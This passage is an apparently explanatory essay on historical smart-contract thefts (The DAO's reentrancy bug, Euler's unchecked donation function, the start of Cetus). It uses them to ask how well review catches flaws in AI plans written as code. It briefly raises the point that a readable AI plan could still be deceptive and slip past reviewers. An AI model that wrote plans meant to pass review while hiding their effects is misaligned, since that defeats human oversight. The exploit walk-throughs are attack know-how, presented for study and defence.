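# What exploits of public, audited smart contracts show about reviewing AI plans written as code

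## Smart contracts, audits and plans written as code

A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds assets and runs as written when someone sends it a transaction. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, each holding a copy and following the same rules for agreeing on the next entries. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain for running programs. Developers have used its contracts, and those of similar blockchains, to build exchanges, lenders and other financial services that work without a bank or broker. This field is usually called decentralised finance, or DeFi. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on these services, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) report that DeFi held more than $253 billion at its peak in December 2021, and that losses came to at least $3.24 billion between April 2018 and April 2022.

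Anyone can inspect the code of these services, and many developers paid experts to check it before launch. The losses are therefore relevant to a proposal from some AI researchers that an AI system should write out its plan in a form people can inspect, such as a program, and not act until a reviewer has approved it. Attackers have been testing a similar arrangement in smart contracts for about a decade, with real money at stake.

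### Accounts, transactions and calls

*Ethereum accounts*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, describes two types of account. A user account belongs to whoever has its private key, a secret number for signing instructions. A contract account has no key, and its code alone determines what happens to its money. Only a user account can start a transaction, because contracts "don't run on their own" (Parisi, Mazza and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering Ethereum, 2nd Edition*).

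Another page of the documentation, *Introduction to smart contracts*, gives a toy example of a cupcake vending machine, written in about thirty lines of Solidity, the language of most Ethereum contracts. The program keeps a table of how many cupcakes each holder has and starts with 100 in its own row. A function called "refill" lets only the owner add stock. A function called "purchase" checks that the buyer has sent at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake and that enough cupcakes remain, then moves the purchased cupcakes from the machine's row to the buyer's. If either check fails, nothing changes.

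To buy a cupcake, a user signs a transaction. It contains the contract's address, the amount of ether to send, and a data field whose first four bytes select the function and whose remaining bytes supply the inputs. The user also sets a limit on gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. The transaction then waits in a pool with other users' transactions until a validator, one of the computers that assemble new blocks of ledger entries, picks it up and executes it. Once the network has finalised the block, the purchase is for practical purposes irreversible, since changing the block would take an attack costing many billions of dollars, by the estimate in *Transactions*.

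If a transaction fails during execution, it is undone, so either all of its operations take effect or none do. Suppose a trader's transaction buys a token on one exchange and sells it on another. If the sale fails, the purchase is undone too, though the trader still pays for the gas. Programmers can also write a contract to catch an error in a call it has made and carry on, in which case only the failed call's effects are undone.

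This all-or-nothing rule makes flash loans possible, which have no counterpart in ordinary banking. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is undone, including the loan. Zhou and colleagues describe traders getting instant access to billions of dollars this way. A reviewer who assumes that only a very rich person could move a given market is therefore wrong.

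The trader's transaction above used two exchanges, which is normal. Any contract can call any other without permission, which developers call composability, so new combinations of contracts keep arising after a review has ended. Contracts cannot fetch facts from outside the blockchain, so a lender that needs a token's price has to read it from an oracle, a source that supplies outside data to contracts.

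According to Solidity's *Expressions and Control Structures*, a contract that calls an unknown contract hands over control, and the unknown contract may then do just about anything. It may even call back into the caller before the caller has finished updating its records. This is reentrancy, the flaw behind the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. The documentation advises updating one's own records before calling other contracts.

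### Code that nobody can change, mostly

Nobody can change a contract's code after it is deployed. The vending machine is a short teaching example. Each of its functions does what its name suggests, and a beginner can follow the whole program in a few minutes. But it has no function for withdrawing the ether. If someone deployed it exactly as printed, nobody, including the owner, could ever recover the buyers' payments. A reader checking the program line by line could easily miss this, because that kind of check covers only the code that is there.

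Developers who want to be able to fix mistakes later split the program into two contracts. Users call the first, a proxy that holds the money and records but very little logic. The proxy stores the address of the second, the logic contract, and on each call runs that contract's code on the proxy's own records and balance. To upgrade the system, the developers deploy a new logic contract and change the stored address. The code of each contract still can't be changed, but calls to the proxy now run the new logic contract's code.

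*Upgrading smart contracts* explains that upgrades let developers fix bugs but require users to trust whoever can change the address. Some projects divide that power with a contract that requires several signatures, say four out of seven. Others use governance proposals, which are published changes or actions, usually executable code, that holders of the project's token vote on whether to run. Many add a timelock, an enforced delay between approval and execution, so that users who dislike a change can leave before it takes effect, but this also delays urgent repairs. An expert's approval of an upgradeable contract covers only the logic that the proxy points to on the day of the review, and that logic may later be replaced.

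### Source code, bytecode and "verified"

Developers write contracts in Solidity or a similar language, and a compiler translates this source code into bytecode, the machine-level instructions that the blockchain executes. The translation loses information, and Sourcify's *What is source code verification?* notes that nobody can recover the source from the bytecode. All bytecode on Ethereum is public, but few people can read it easily, so "anyone can read the contract" usually means the developers have also published their source.

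To check that the published source matches the deployed contract, a verification service compiles the source again with the same settings and compares the result with the deployed bytecode. If they agree, the contract has verified source. *Verifying smart contracts* points out that a dishonest developer can still pass this check with misleading comments, because comments and variable names have no effect on the instructions. A stricter test also compares a fingerprint of the original source files, which changes if a single byte does. Most developers have not used it so far.

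The word "verified" can mislead here, because verified source only has to match the bytecode and may be full of bugs. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, the code meets a specification, a statement of what the code is supposed to do. *Formal verification of smart contracts* describes such a proof as a stronger guarantee than testing.

Two gaps remain between what people read and what runs. Ethereum executes bytecode, but Dafny (2025), the project behind a programming language designed for proofs, observes that most security work examines the source code. The second gap is in the transaction, whose data field is a string of digits that most users cannot interpret. Ethereum's developers call approving it anyway "blind signing", and have drawn up a standard for translating the digits into a plain sentence before the user signs.

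### Audits and bug bounties

An audit is a time-limited expert review of code. The developers and the audit firm first agree which files it will cover, and the firm reviews one snapshot of them, since the developers will probably keep editing. The auditors read the code by hand and compare it with the documentation and the developers' account of what the code should do. They also run tools that search for known patterns of error or test the functions with many random inputs. They list each problem in a draft report and grade its severity, commonly on a scale from "informational" to "critical". The developers then fix the problems or explain why they won't. The auditors check the fixes, and the final report, which the developers usually publish, lists the findings and what was done about each one.

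Such a review typically takes a few weeks, happens once and earns the firm a fixed fee, according to *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025), a study of nearly 10,000 audit reports. The depth varies a lot. The industry standard from the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance (EEA) has three levels: the lowest for automated checks, the next for a manual audit and the highest for a full review of logic and documentation. A user cannot tell from the word "audited" alone which of these took place.

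It also doesn't tell them how much of the system the auditors looked at. Scroll's *Audits & Bug Bounty Program* is unusually clear about this. Scroll, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, had three firms review the circuits behind its cryptographic proofs, two review the bridge and rollup contracts that connect it to Ethereum, and one analyse the software that its computers run. Some firms worked on more than one part. Dividing the work this way puts specialists where they are most useful, but they could all miss a fault in how the parts fit together. Audits also go out of date, so the developers of UMA, an oracle project, have one firm audit each incremental upgrade, according to UMA's *Audit & Bug Bounty Programs*.

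A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for vulnerabilities they report in deployed code. Usually anyone can take part. The payment rises with the severity of the flaw, and the offer stays open as long as the project chooses to fund it. Some projects run their own programme. Others use a platform, which, as Consensys' *Bug Bounty Programs* explains, may manage the programme or only advertise it to researchers. Audits and bounties are mostly used at different stages of a project. In the data of Landsman and colleagues, hired firms conducted over 91% of the reviews before launch, and bounty hunters conducted 77% of those after it.

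Audit firms and bounty hunters also have different incentives. An audit firm on a fixed fee earns the same whether it finds ten flaws or none, though its reputation suffers if a client later loses money. A bounty hunter earns nothing without a finding, which is a good reason to look hard. But an unclaimed bounty is difficult to interpret, because it may mean that the code is sound or that the reward was too small for anyone to look. A hunter who finds a serious flaw can also exploit it instead of reporting it. Loss statistics provide mixed evidence on whether either kind of review lowers the risk of theft.

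### Plans written as code

A code plan is a program that an AI system writes to state what it intends to do, and that a person or tool reviews before it runs. Suppose a company asks an AI system to pay September's invoices, and the system submits this:

```
for invoice in invoices(month="September", status="approved"):
    if invoice.amount <= 5000:
        pay(invoice.supplier, invoice.amount)
    else:
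        ask_manager(invoice)
```

These five lines are better than a promise to "handle the invoices sensibly", because a reviewer can see that no payment above 5,000 will go out without a manager's approval. But they don't show who can mark an invoice as approved, or which bank account "supplier" will refer to when the program runs. Two invoices for 4,900 might be a single bill that someone split to stay under the limit. To find out, the reviewer would have to look at the data and the other programs this one calls.

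In the invoice example, one system proposes a plan, a person or another system evaluates it, and a third carries it out. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, argues for organising powerful AI this way. In *The Open Agency Model* he contrasts a single opaque agent, which both plans and acts, with an "open agency". In an open agency, people prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models produce a variety of plans. Various critics help to choose among the plans, most of which are discarded. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule. Drexler is describing roles, and the same large model could in principle fill all of them.

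The plans Drexler describes must be explicit enough for other systems to act on, but they need not be programs. He thinks that people may be able to read them too, "with caveats", and that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. One commenter on the post replied that a readable plan could still be deceptive, so reviewers would also need to examine what went on inside the model while it was writing.

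A second commenter argued that choosing one plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits of information about what the chooser wants (since $2^{32}$ is about 4.3 billion), whereas a plan for an advanced task would run to kilobytes at the very least. Nearly all of the content therefore comes from the proposer. The argument seems right about steering, but it is weaker against review as a safeguard, because a one-bit "no" to a disastrous plan may be very valuable, provided the reviewer recognises the disaster in the text.

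The researcher davidad sketched a related design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, but has since largely replaced it with a research programme called Safeguarded AI. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, proposed intent compilation, which turns a person's half-specified purpose into artifacts that others can inspect and that bind what the system then does. They distinguish closed worlds, where a way of checking the answer largely comes with the problem, from open ones, where no single checker exists; paying invoices is an open-world problem.

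### What a reader of the code knows

If everyone can read a program, and experts have approved it, what does anyone know about what it will do?

For smart contracts it is possible to put this quite exactly. Zhou and colleagues write the working of a blockchain as a function $T$, which takes the current state $s$ (all the balances and records) and a transaction $tx$, and returns the next state:

$$s' = T(s, tx)$$

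The network processes a block of transactions by applying the same function to each in turn, starting each time from the previous result. Given the same state and the same transaction, every computer on the network gets the same answer. A reviewer can see the contract's contribution to $T$, but not the states the contract will run in, the transactions strangers will send, or the other contracts they will write. To know what the program will do, she needs a claim that holds for *all* of them.

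Such a claim is an invariant, a condition that should hold in every reachable state. One simple invariant of the vending machine is that the cupcakes in the table add up to 100 plus whatever the owner has added. This is true at the start. A refill raises both sides by the same amount, and a purchase only moves cupcakes from one row to another. No other function touches the table, so the condition always holds, whatever anyone sends. This is a small example of formal verification. The proof is valid, but it doesn't address the ether stuck inside the machine, because the invariant covers only cupcakes.

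Smart contracts are a good test of the question because they combine features that are hard to find together elsewhere. The code is public, so outsiders can examine what the reviewers saw. The attackers are well paid. The average breach in the sample of Landsman and colleagues cost its victims more than $20 million. Attackers can also rehearse, since anyone can copy the blockchain's current state onto a private machine and test transactions there before sending a real one. And the blockchain keeps a public, timestamped record of the thefts carried out on it. Zhou and colleagues were able to study 181 incidents over four years and compare them with 30 audit reports and 77 academic papers.

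## The DAO theft of 2016 and the reentrancy bug

Suppose a contract holds 100 ether for its users, and its records credit 10 of them to an attacker. To pay someone out, the contract runs these lines, written here in plain words instead of Solidity:

```
function withdraw():
    amount = balance[caller]
    send amount to caller
    balance[caller] = 0
```

Nothing goes wrong when the caller is an ordinary user account, but the caller may be another contract. A contract can have a default function, which runs whenever someone sends it ether. The attacker writes one that calls "withdraw" again.

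The attacker starts by calling "withdraw" once. The contract looks up his balance, finds 10 and sends 10 ether, which triggers his default function. That function calls "withdraw" again before the first call has reached its last line, which sets his balance to zero. The contract therefore still finds a balance of 10 and sends another 10 ether. Ten nested calls empty the contract. The attacker's function then stops calling, and each of the ten unfinished calls runs its last line and sets his balance to zero. The other users' balances still add up to 90 ether, but the contract has no ether left to pay them.

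The attacker has to count his calls and stop after the tenth. An eleventh would try to withdraw ether that the contract no longer has, and unless his code caught the error, the failure would also undo the ten successful payments.

If the last two lines are swapped, the contract sets the balance to zero before it sends the money. The attacker still gets his 10 ether, and his default function calls back as before, but the balance is now zero, so the contract sends nothing more.

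The invariant is that the ether in the contract should never fall below the total of the recorded balances. With the original order, every withdrawal briefly breaks it. After sending 10 of its 100 ether, the contract holds 90 while its records still show 100. An honest user never notices because the next line updates the records, but the attacker's code runs before that line.

In June 2016, Peter Vessenes, founder of the Blockchain Foundation, published a warning that included code of this kind (reproduced on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site). About a week later, someone used the same trick to take roughly a third of the money in The DAO.

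### The split function

The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization") was a venture capital fund without managers. Anyone could buy its tokens with ether, and the holders voted on which projects to finance. Slock.it, a German start-up, had written the code as a template from which anyone could launch such a fund. In *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned*, Slock.it's founder, Jentzsch (2016), recalls that The DAO raised about 12 million ether in four weeks, worth about $150 million, which was about ten times what anyone could have expected. It held about 15% of all the ether in existence.

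Holders could sell their tokens but couldn't redeem them directly for ether. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) describes how a holder could leave. He submitted a special proposal to split off a new fund, usually with himself as its curator, the person who approves the addresses that a fund may pay. After at least seven days, he called a function named splitDAO, which moved his share of the ether into the new fund, a "child DAO" running the same code. The ether had to stay there for another 27 days.

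Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the theft through the code within about a day of it. He was then a PhD student at Cornell. The function he started from looks roughly like this, once one leaves out the details:

```
function splitDAO(proposal):
    share = balance[caller] * savedEther / savedTokens
    send share to the child DAO
    withdrawRewardFor(caller)
    balance[caller] = 0
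```

The first line calculates the caller's share from his token balance, the fund's ether and the total number of tokens. The contract used fixed values for the last two, saved with the proposal, so the share came out the same every time, however little ether remained.

The next line moved the ether to the child DAO. The child DAO was Slock.it's code, so the attacker could not interfere at this point. His chance came one line later, with the call to withdrawRewardFor, which paid departing holders any profits they were still owed from projects the fund had financed. This function calculated the reward and passed it to another function, payOut, which sent the ether to the holder. If the holder was a contract, the payment ran that contract's default function. Because payOut also forwarded all of the transaction's remaining gas, the attacker's code could keep running for as long as he was willing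 to pay.

His default function called splitDAO again with the same proposal. His token balance had not changed yet, so another full share went to the child DAO, followed by another reward, which ran his default function again. Daian found page after page of these rewards, each only 0.00000002 ether, one for each nested call. They mattered only because each one ran the attacker's code before his balance changed, and a reward of zero would have worked too. The check in withdrawRewardFor stopped the function only if the holder was due less than he had already received. When both figures were zero, the function made a payment of zero, which still ran his code.

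Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest, which capped the gain from one chain of calls. Daian estimated that gain at about thirty times the attacker's proper share. When the chain ended, each unfinished call would run its last line and set his balance to zero, which should have left him with no tokens.

The last line of splitDAO set the caller's token balance to zero, which would have stopped the attacker from using the same tokens again. He avoided this with the fund's ordinary transfer function, which lets holders send tokens to someone else. In the deepest of the nested calls, his contract moved all his tokens to a second account he controlled, so splitDAO zeroed an account that was already empty. He then sent the tokens back and began again. Daian missed this step at first, even with the attacker's transactions in front of him, and added it in an update to his post.

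The attacker moved a total of about 3.6 million ether to their child DAO, according to the timeline in BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"*. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, put the loss at more than $60 million. Other reports gave lower figures, partly because the price of ether fell sharply as the news spread.

### Why the repaired version was still vulnerable

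Slock.it had already written a repair. In version 1.0 of the template, withdrawRewardFor paid the reward before recording the payment, which is the mistake from the example above. Version 1.1 recorded the payment first, so if an attacker called back into the function, it would calculate a reward of zero.

But version 1.1 still made the payment of zero, which ran the recipient's default function with plenty of gas, and splitDAO still moved the ether before it updated the balance. So the attacker could have emptied version 1.1 the same way.

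Daian argued that the repaired withdrawRewardFor was safe by itself, and that splitDAO would have been safe if it hadn't called withdrawRewardFor, but that the combination could be exploited. He thought this was probably why so many people had missed the flaw, since reviewers tend to examine functions one at a time and assume that a call to a secure subroutine will behave securely.

Daian was guessing about other people's habits and didn't interview any reviewers, but the history of version 1.1 fits his guess well. Its developers knew about the bug and how to fix it. They fixed it correctly in the function where someone had pointed it out, but left the same mistake in the function that called that one.

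A reviewer can guard against this with a rule from Ethereum Contract Security Techniques and Tips' *Known Attacks*: treat any function that calls an untrusted contract as untrusted too. payOut calls a stranger's contract, which makes it untrusted. withdrawRewardFor calls payOut and is therefore untrusted as well, so splitDAO has to finish its bookkeeping before calling withdrawRewardFor. Applying the rule means tracing every chain of calls to its end, because the line in splitDAO that pays the reward doesn't show that splitDAO might start again before that line has finished.

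People disagreed about whether Solidity was to blame for the bug. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, a blog post from the day of the theft, argued that a good language for secure code has no implicit actions, so that readers can plainly see what a program does, and that Solidity did not meet this standard. A few days earlier, Taylor Gerring of the Ethereum Foundation had said in CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* that the bug was a mistake a programmer might make, not an inherent problem with Solidity. Both views can be right, because a careful programmer could avoid the bug in Solidity, but the language did little to help a reader notice it.

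### Who had looked, and for what

Reentrancy was known before 2016. Sirer (2026) writes in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* that his colleague Andrew Miller warned about it in August 2014, before Ethereum launched. An audit of Ethereum's virtual machine by the firm Least Authority had also identified it as a danger for applications.

The DAO's code was public from the start. Jentzsch writes that Slock.it published it so that anyone could audit it and deliberately kept it simple, leaving out more elaborate voting schemes. Slock.it also had the designer of Solidity review it. Hacking Distributed remarked that if he couldn't make something like The DAO secure, no one could.

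Slock.it also hired a security firm, Deja Vu Security, but it is hard to establish what the firm did. In its announcement, Slock.it described a review of "the generic DAO framework smart contracts", meaning the template. The DAO was one of several funds launched from version 1.0 of the template, so a review of all the template's functions would have included splitDAO. But Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* pointed out that the only report Slock.it linked to was three pages long. After the theft, the firm's chief executive declined to discuss the work without the client's written consent, and Techdirt could not tell whether a rigorous audit had taken place.

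So The DAO is weak evidence about what a thorough audit can catch. It is better evidence of how people used the fact that a review had happened. The promoters wrote that they were assuming the base contract was secure, citing "the community verification and a private security audit". After the theft, Slock.it's chief operating officer, Stephan Tual, called the bug "unthinkable" and said thousands of pairs of eyes had missed it. Each reader could reasonably assume that someone else had done the difficult checking.

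Mark, Zamfir and Sirer studied the fund closely and called for a moratorium on its proposals on 26 May. Ten years later, Sirer described the theft as an exploit of some of the vulnerabilities they had warned about. But according to the document's own summary, its seven concerns were about incentives. For example, a holder who voted against a proposal could not leave until the vote was over. Someone who expected a proposal to lose money would do better to leave at once than to vote no, so bad proposals would face too little opposition. They also described a "stalking attack", in which an attacker buys into a departing holder's child DAO and blocks him from getting his money out. They went through the split procedure step by step, mentioning splitDAO by name, to look for ways to abuse the rules.

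CoinDesk reconstructed how the warning about reentrancy reached The DAO in early June. A GitHub user, chriseth, mentioned the attack in passing, and Vessenes wrote his blog post about it. Developers of Maker, another Ethereum project, read the post and tested the attack successfully on their own contract. A member of The DAO's forum, eththrowa, saw Maker's report and confirmed that The DAO had the same flaw. Tual replied promptly and linked to a fix a day later.

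The web address of eththrowa's post, which ForkLog links to, describes the flaw as one that would let users steal rewards. That was true, and it seems to have shaped Slock.it's response. Slock.it repaired the reward function and announced on 12 June that no DAO funds were at risk, because the fund had not yet financed any projects and so had no rewards to pay out. The argument was sound for rewards, but the 12 million ether were in the main fund, which was exposed through the function that called the reward function.

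By then the attack was probably under way. WithSecure Labs (2016), a security research group, inferred that the attacker had submitted his split proposal on about 10 June, because splits took at least seven days. That was a day after a blog post explained the bug. He called the proposal "Lonely, so Lonely", and it looked like any other request to leave. Even if version 1.1 had worked, it would have arrived too late, because Slock.it had planned a two-week public review, after which the fund's 23,000 voting members would have had to agree to the change.

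According to *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021), a computer science professor at Cornell was examining the code on Monday 13 June. The theft began four days later, on Friday 17 June. Daian ended his analysis by thanking Sirer, who had told him about the attack before it was public, and wrote that the two of them had been "so damn close".

### The waiting period and the fork

The attacker faced the same delay as anyone else leaving The DAO. His ether was in a child DAO that could not pay out for about 27 days. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's creator, made this the main point of his public notice on the day of the theft, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (Buterin, 2016). He explained that Ethereum itself was working correctly and that the attacker could withdraw nothing during that time, even if nobody acted.

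He also passed on a proposal for using the time. Miners, who assembled Ethereum's blocks in those years, would install new software that rejected any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. This would freeze the stolen ether without reversing any transactions, and leave time to discuss whether the token holders could get it back.

In the end, most of the network adopted a hard fork on 20 July 2016, a change to the network's rules that computers running the old software do not accept. The fork returned the money to the investors. It came 33 days after the theft, so the 27 days had already run out. But the attacker also needed a proposal in his child DAO to pay himself, and under the rules that Mark and colleagues describe, voting on such a proposal lasted at least 14 days. He could not have had the ether before about 28 July.

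Nobody had designed the waiting period as a defence against theft. Critics had rightly objected that it made leaving the fund slow and risky. On the day of the theft it trapped the honest investors as well. They could not withdraw their money directly, and any child DAO they moved to would have the same bug. Daian noticed that the attacker had voted yes on the split proposals due after his own, which allowed him to join other holders' child DAOs and steal from them again.

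The delay only gained time for a remedy outside the contract, which required the people who ran the network to agree to change its records. They were willing to do so for an unusually large theft. The attacker's child DAO held about 5% of all ether, and another 10% was still at risk. A victim who lost a few thousand dollars could hardly have expected the same response. In the same notice, Buterin advised developers not to put more than about $10 million into a single contract until they had better tools and more experience with such bugs, except where the community could easily correct the contract by a fork.

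### Should the code or the intention count?

Shortly after the theft, an anonymous letter purportedly from the attacker appeared online. The writer said they had examined the code carefully, found a feature "where splitting is rewarded with additional ether", and used it to rightfully claim 3,641,694 ether. They threatened to sue anyone who froze or seized it.

The promoters' own statements supported this argument. The fund's website described The DAO as "immutable, unstoppable, and irrefutable computer code". In March, Tual had said on Twitter that "code is law" and that smart contracts, not legal systems, protected the customer.

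Hacking Distributed had no sympathy with the promoters' claims, but thought that the attacker had a point, because calling something a bug requires a specification of the intended behaviour. The DAO had none, and its code contained hardly any comments. The author suspected that if the attacker had lost money by mistake, the developers would have kept it and told him that this was how programmed money worked. The author also worried about the precedent a reversal would set, since a smart contract that people can revert seems no better than a paper one. Others objected to a fork as a bailout, or as a sign that a few people controlled a supposedly decentralised network.

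On the other side, William Mougayar, a commentator on blockchains, argued that the attacker was a thief because the fund existed to finance companies and he wanted to keep the money. Mougayar also accused him of offering bribes to miners who refused to follow the fork, and thought the circumstances justified extraordinary measures. Techdirt added that people have to be able to trust smart contracts to do what they are supposed to do, especially when millions of dollars depend on them.

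The letter's reading of the code seems weak even when judged by the code alone. splitDAO ends by setting the caller's balance to zero, which would be pointless if holders were meant to split the same tokens repeatedly. A competent reader could therefore work out the rule, one share for each token, from the program. Everyone also knew roughly what the fund was for. Hacking Distributed's complaint about the missing specification still stands, but it supports the narrower conclusion that nobody had a written standard to check the code against before the launch.

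The two sides never settled the argument, and the network split. Those who thought the code's outcome should stand kept using the original ledger, which left the attacker's gains in place, and called it Ethereum Classic. Sirer reports that Ethereum Classic's total market value is now far less than 1% of Ethereum's.

### Later forms of the bug and the defences against them

Sirer writes that audits became standard practice after the theft. Besides updating the records first, developers could prevent reentrancy with a lock, which Vessenes had also described. A lock is a marker that a function sets when it starts and clears when it finishes. If someone calls the function while the marker is set, the call fails.

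Attacks continued anyway. *A Historical Collection of Reentrancy Attacks* (pcaversaccio, 2022), a list that the developer has kept updating, records more than fifty between June 2016 and July 2023. It divides them into five forms. In the example at the start of this section, the attacker calls back into the same function. The other four forms work across functions, across contracts, across blockchains, or through functions that only read data.

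As an example of an attack across functions, suppose the developer of the contract with 100 ether has put a lock on "withdraw" but left the lines in the unsafe order. The contract also has a "transfer" function, which lets users assign their balance to someone else. The attacker withdraws his 10 ether. When his default function runs, the lock stops him from calling "withdraw", so he calls "transfer" and assigns his balance of 10 to an accomplice. "withdraw" then finishes and sets the attacker's own balance, already zero, to zero. He now has 10 ether, and the accomplice has a balance of 10 and can repeat the attack. After ten rounds the contract is empty. The DAO's attacker did something similar when he moved his tokens away during a split. Updating the balance before sending the money prevents this attack, but a lock prevents it only if it also covers "transfer".

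A lock on every function of a contract doesn't cover other contracts. Suppose a separate token contract keeps the balances, and the paying contract calls it to cancel a user's tokens after sending the user ether. During the payment, an attacker can call the token contract directly and transfer the tokens, because that contract doesn't check the paying contract's lock. Cancelling the tokens before paying would prevent this, but the developer has to notice that the two contracts share a record, which is harder when different teams wrote them. Locks also depend on the compiler, and a compiler bug that disabled them affected the exchange Curve in 2023.

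Some token contracts include a callback that runs code of the holder's choosing when his tokens are about to move. Suppose a lender's deposit function reads a customer's balance of 100 tokens, collects a new deposit of 1 token, and then records a balance of 101. The customer can use the callback to withdraw his 100 tokens in the middle of the deposit. The deposit function still uses the balance it read earlier and records 101, so the customer has 101 tokens on account as well as the 100 he withdrew.

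In April 2020 attackers used imBTC, a token with callbacks that represents bitcoin on Ethereum, in two reentrancy attacks. pcaversaccio dates the attack on a pool on the exchange Uniswap to the 18th and the one on the lender Lendf.Me to the 19th. An auditor who reads only a lender's code sees an ordinary instruction to collect tokens and can't tell whether it will let an attacker's code run. That depends on the token's code, and a lender may start to accept a new token long after the audit. Updating balances before the call is also awkward for deposits, because a lender that wants to credit only the tokens that arrive can't know the amount until the call is over. A lock that covers both deposits and withdrawals stops the attack.

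The read-only form is the hardest to see, because the contract that the attacker re-enters may lose nothing. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 100 tokens, each token worth one ether, and has issued 100 shares. Each share is worth 2 ether. The attacker cashes in 50 shares. The pool cancels them, sends him 50 ether, and then sends him 50 tokens. The arrival of the ether runs his default function while the pool still has 50 ether and all 100 tokens, but only 50 shares remain. The pool's share price at that moment is 150 divided by 50, or 3 ether. The attacker then requests a loan from a lender that accepts the pool's shares as collateral. The lender reads the price from the pool, values his other shares at one and a half times their worth, and lends him too much. Then the pool sends the tokens and the price returns to 2 ether. pcaversaccio's list includes an attack of this kind on the lender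 QuickSwap Lend in October 2022.

The pool in this example may have a lock on every function that changes its records. Developers often leave functions that only report a figure unlocked because they look harmless. The lender may also have a lock, but it doesn't stop the attacker, who calls the lender only once. To be safe, the lender must check whether the pool is in the middle of a withdrawal before relying on the price, which it can do only if the pool's developers have provided a way to check.

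## Contracts that failed after several audits: Euler, Cetus and Balancer

Euler, Cetus and Balancer are better tests of auditing than The DAO. All three projects hired several audit firms and still lost a combined total of about $540 million between 2023 and 2025. Most of the firms have since explained what they had and hadn't checked.

### Euler: a donation without a solvency check

Euler, a lender on Ethereum, recorded a customer's collateral in one kind of token and debts in another. If the debts outgrew the collateral, anyone could liquidate the account by taking over its debt and receiving its collateral at a discount. The discount grew as the account got worse and could reach 20%, according to the audit firm Veridise.

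Customers could also lend to themselves by depositing tokens, borrowing against them, depositing what they had borrowed and repeating the process. ImmuneBytes' *Liquidate Thyself and Walk Away* estimates that a customer could build a position roughly 19 times their own money this way. A "mint" function did the same in one step by creating equal amounts of collateral and debt.

In July 2022 Euler's token holders approved a change that added a function called donateToReserves. It let a customer give some of his collateral to Euler's reserves, for everyone's benefit. In plain words it did this:

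```
function donateToReserves(amount):
    collateral[caller] = collateral[caller] - amount
    reserves = reserves + amount
```

The donation function needed one more line to check that the caller could still cover his debts. Veridise notes that every other function that moved customers' funds made this check. Nobody noticed the omission, probably because a person who gives money away seems to hurt only himself.

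On 13 March 2023 an attacker used two contracts, one to run up debts and one to liquidate them. Hacken, a security firm, published the amounts for one round in WETH, a token worth one ether. The attacker took a flash loan of 20,895 WETH and deposited 13,930 of it with the first contract. Hacken also gives 13,930 as the amount minted each time, but the attacker could not then have donated 69,650 later. The figure is probably missing a digit, so the table uses 139,300, which fits the other amounts. The table leaves out interest.

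| Step | Collateral | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit 13,930 | 13,930 | 0 |
| Mint 139,300 | 153,230 | 139,300 |
| Repay 6,965 | 153,230 | 132,335 |
| Mint another 139,300 | 292,530 | 271,635 |
| Donate 69,650 | 222,880 | 271,635 |

Before the donation, the account's collateral exceeded its debt by 20,895 WETH, exactly the amount of the flash loan. The donation left the collateral 48,755 WETH short of the debt, so the second contract could liquidate the account. At a discount of 20%, that contract would receive all 222,880 WETH of the collateral and take over only about 178,300 of the debt, a gain of about 44,600. It withdrew 28,994 WETH, probably all that was left in the pool. The attacker repaid the flash loan and kept 8,099 WETH.

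The donation cost the attacker nothing, because he had created the donated collateral by borrowing and never meant to repay the loan. The first contract ended up with no collateral and debts of about 93,000 WETH, and Euler's other customers bore the loss. CertiK's *Euler Finance Incident Analysis* puts the total loss across five pools at about $197 million.

*How did the Euler Finance hack happen?* (Nightingale, 2024) attributes the theft to the combination of the missing check, loans used as their own collateral and the growing liquidation discount. The last two were deliberate features, and neither had caused such a loss before Euler added the donation function.

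Euler had six auditors, according to *Euler Finance*, an article on Rekt, a site that chronicles DeFi thefts. One of them, Omniscia, said in a post-mortem that none of its audits had covered the donation function and that another auditor had reviewed it, the news site CryptoPotato reports. The flaw in the function then stayed on the blockchain for eight months.

Euler changed its code after most of its audits, but it also had the change reviewed. According to Veridise, finding the missing check is easy, but proving that someone can profit from it requires knowledge of the whole system. Veridise therefore advises auditing every upgrade against the whole system.

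A test could also have found the flaw. After the theft, a developer, anajuliabit, wrote one to check that no action leaves an account with more debt than its collateral can cover, after adjusting both for risk. The test fails because a call to donateToReserves breaks this invariant. Anajuliabit already knew about the flaw, but a lender's developers could have stated the invariant without having any particular attack in mind.

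Euler recovered the money it lost (BlockSec, 2023), and by 11 April a firm had audited a contract for returning it to customers. But BlockSec also reports that deposits had fallen from $264 million to $10 million. The chief technology officer of Euler Labs, which develops the system, later wrote that trust was gone by the time the second version launched.

### Cetus: an overflow check with the wrong bound

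Cetus was the largest exchange on Sui, a blockchain whose contracts developers write in a language called Move. Its pools each held two tokens, and traders swapped one for the other. The tokens came from investors, who earned fees. An investor chose a price range and an amount of "liquidity", which determined his share of the pool within that range, and the contract calculated how many tokens he had to pay in. For a range above the current price, the formula was

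$$\text{payment} = \frac{L \times (q_1 - q_0) \times 2^{64}}{q_0 \times q_1}$$

where $L$ is the liquidity, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the square roots of the lowest and highest prices, stored as large whole numbers.

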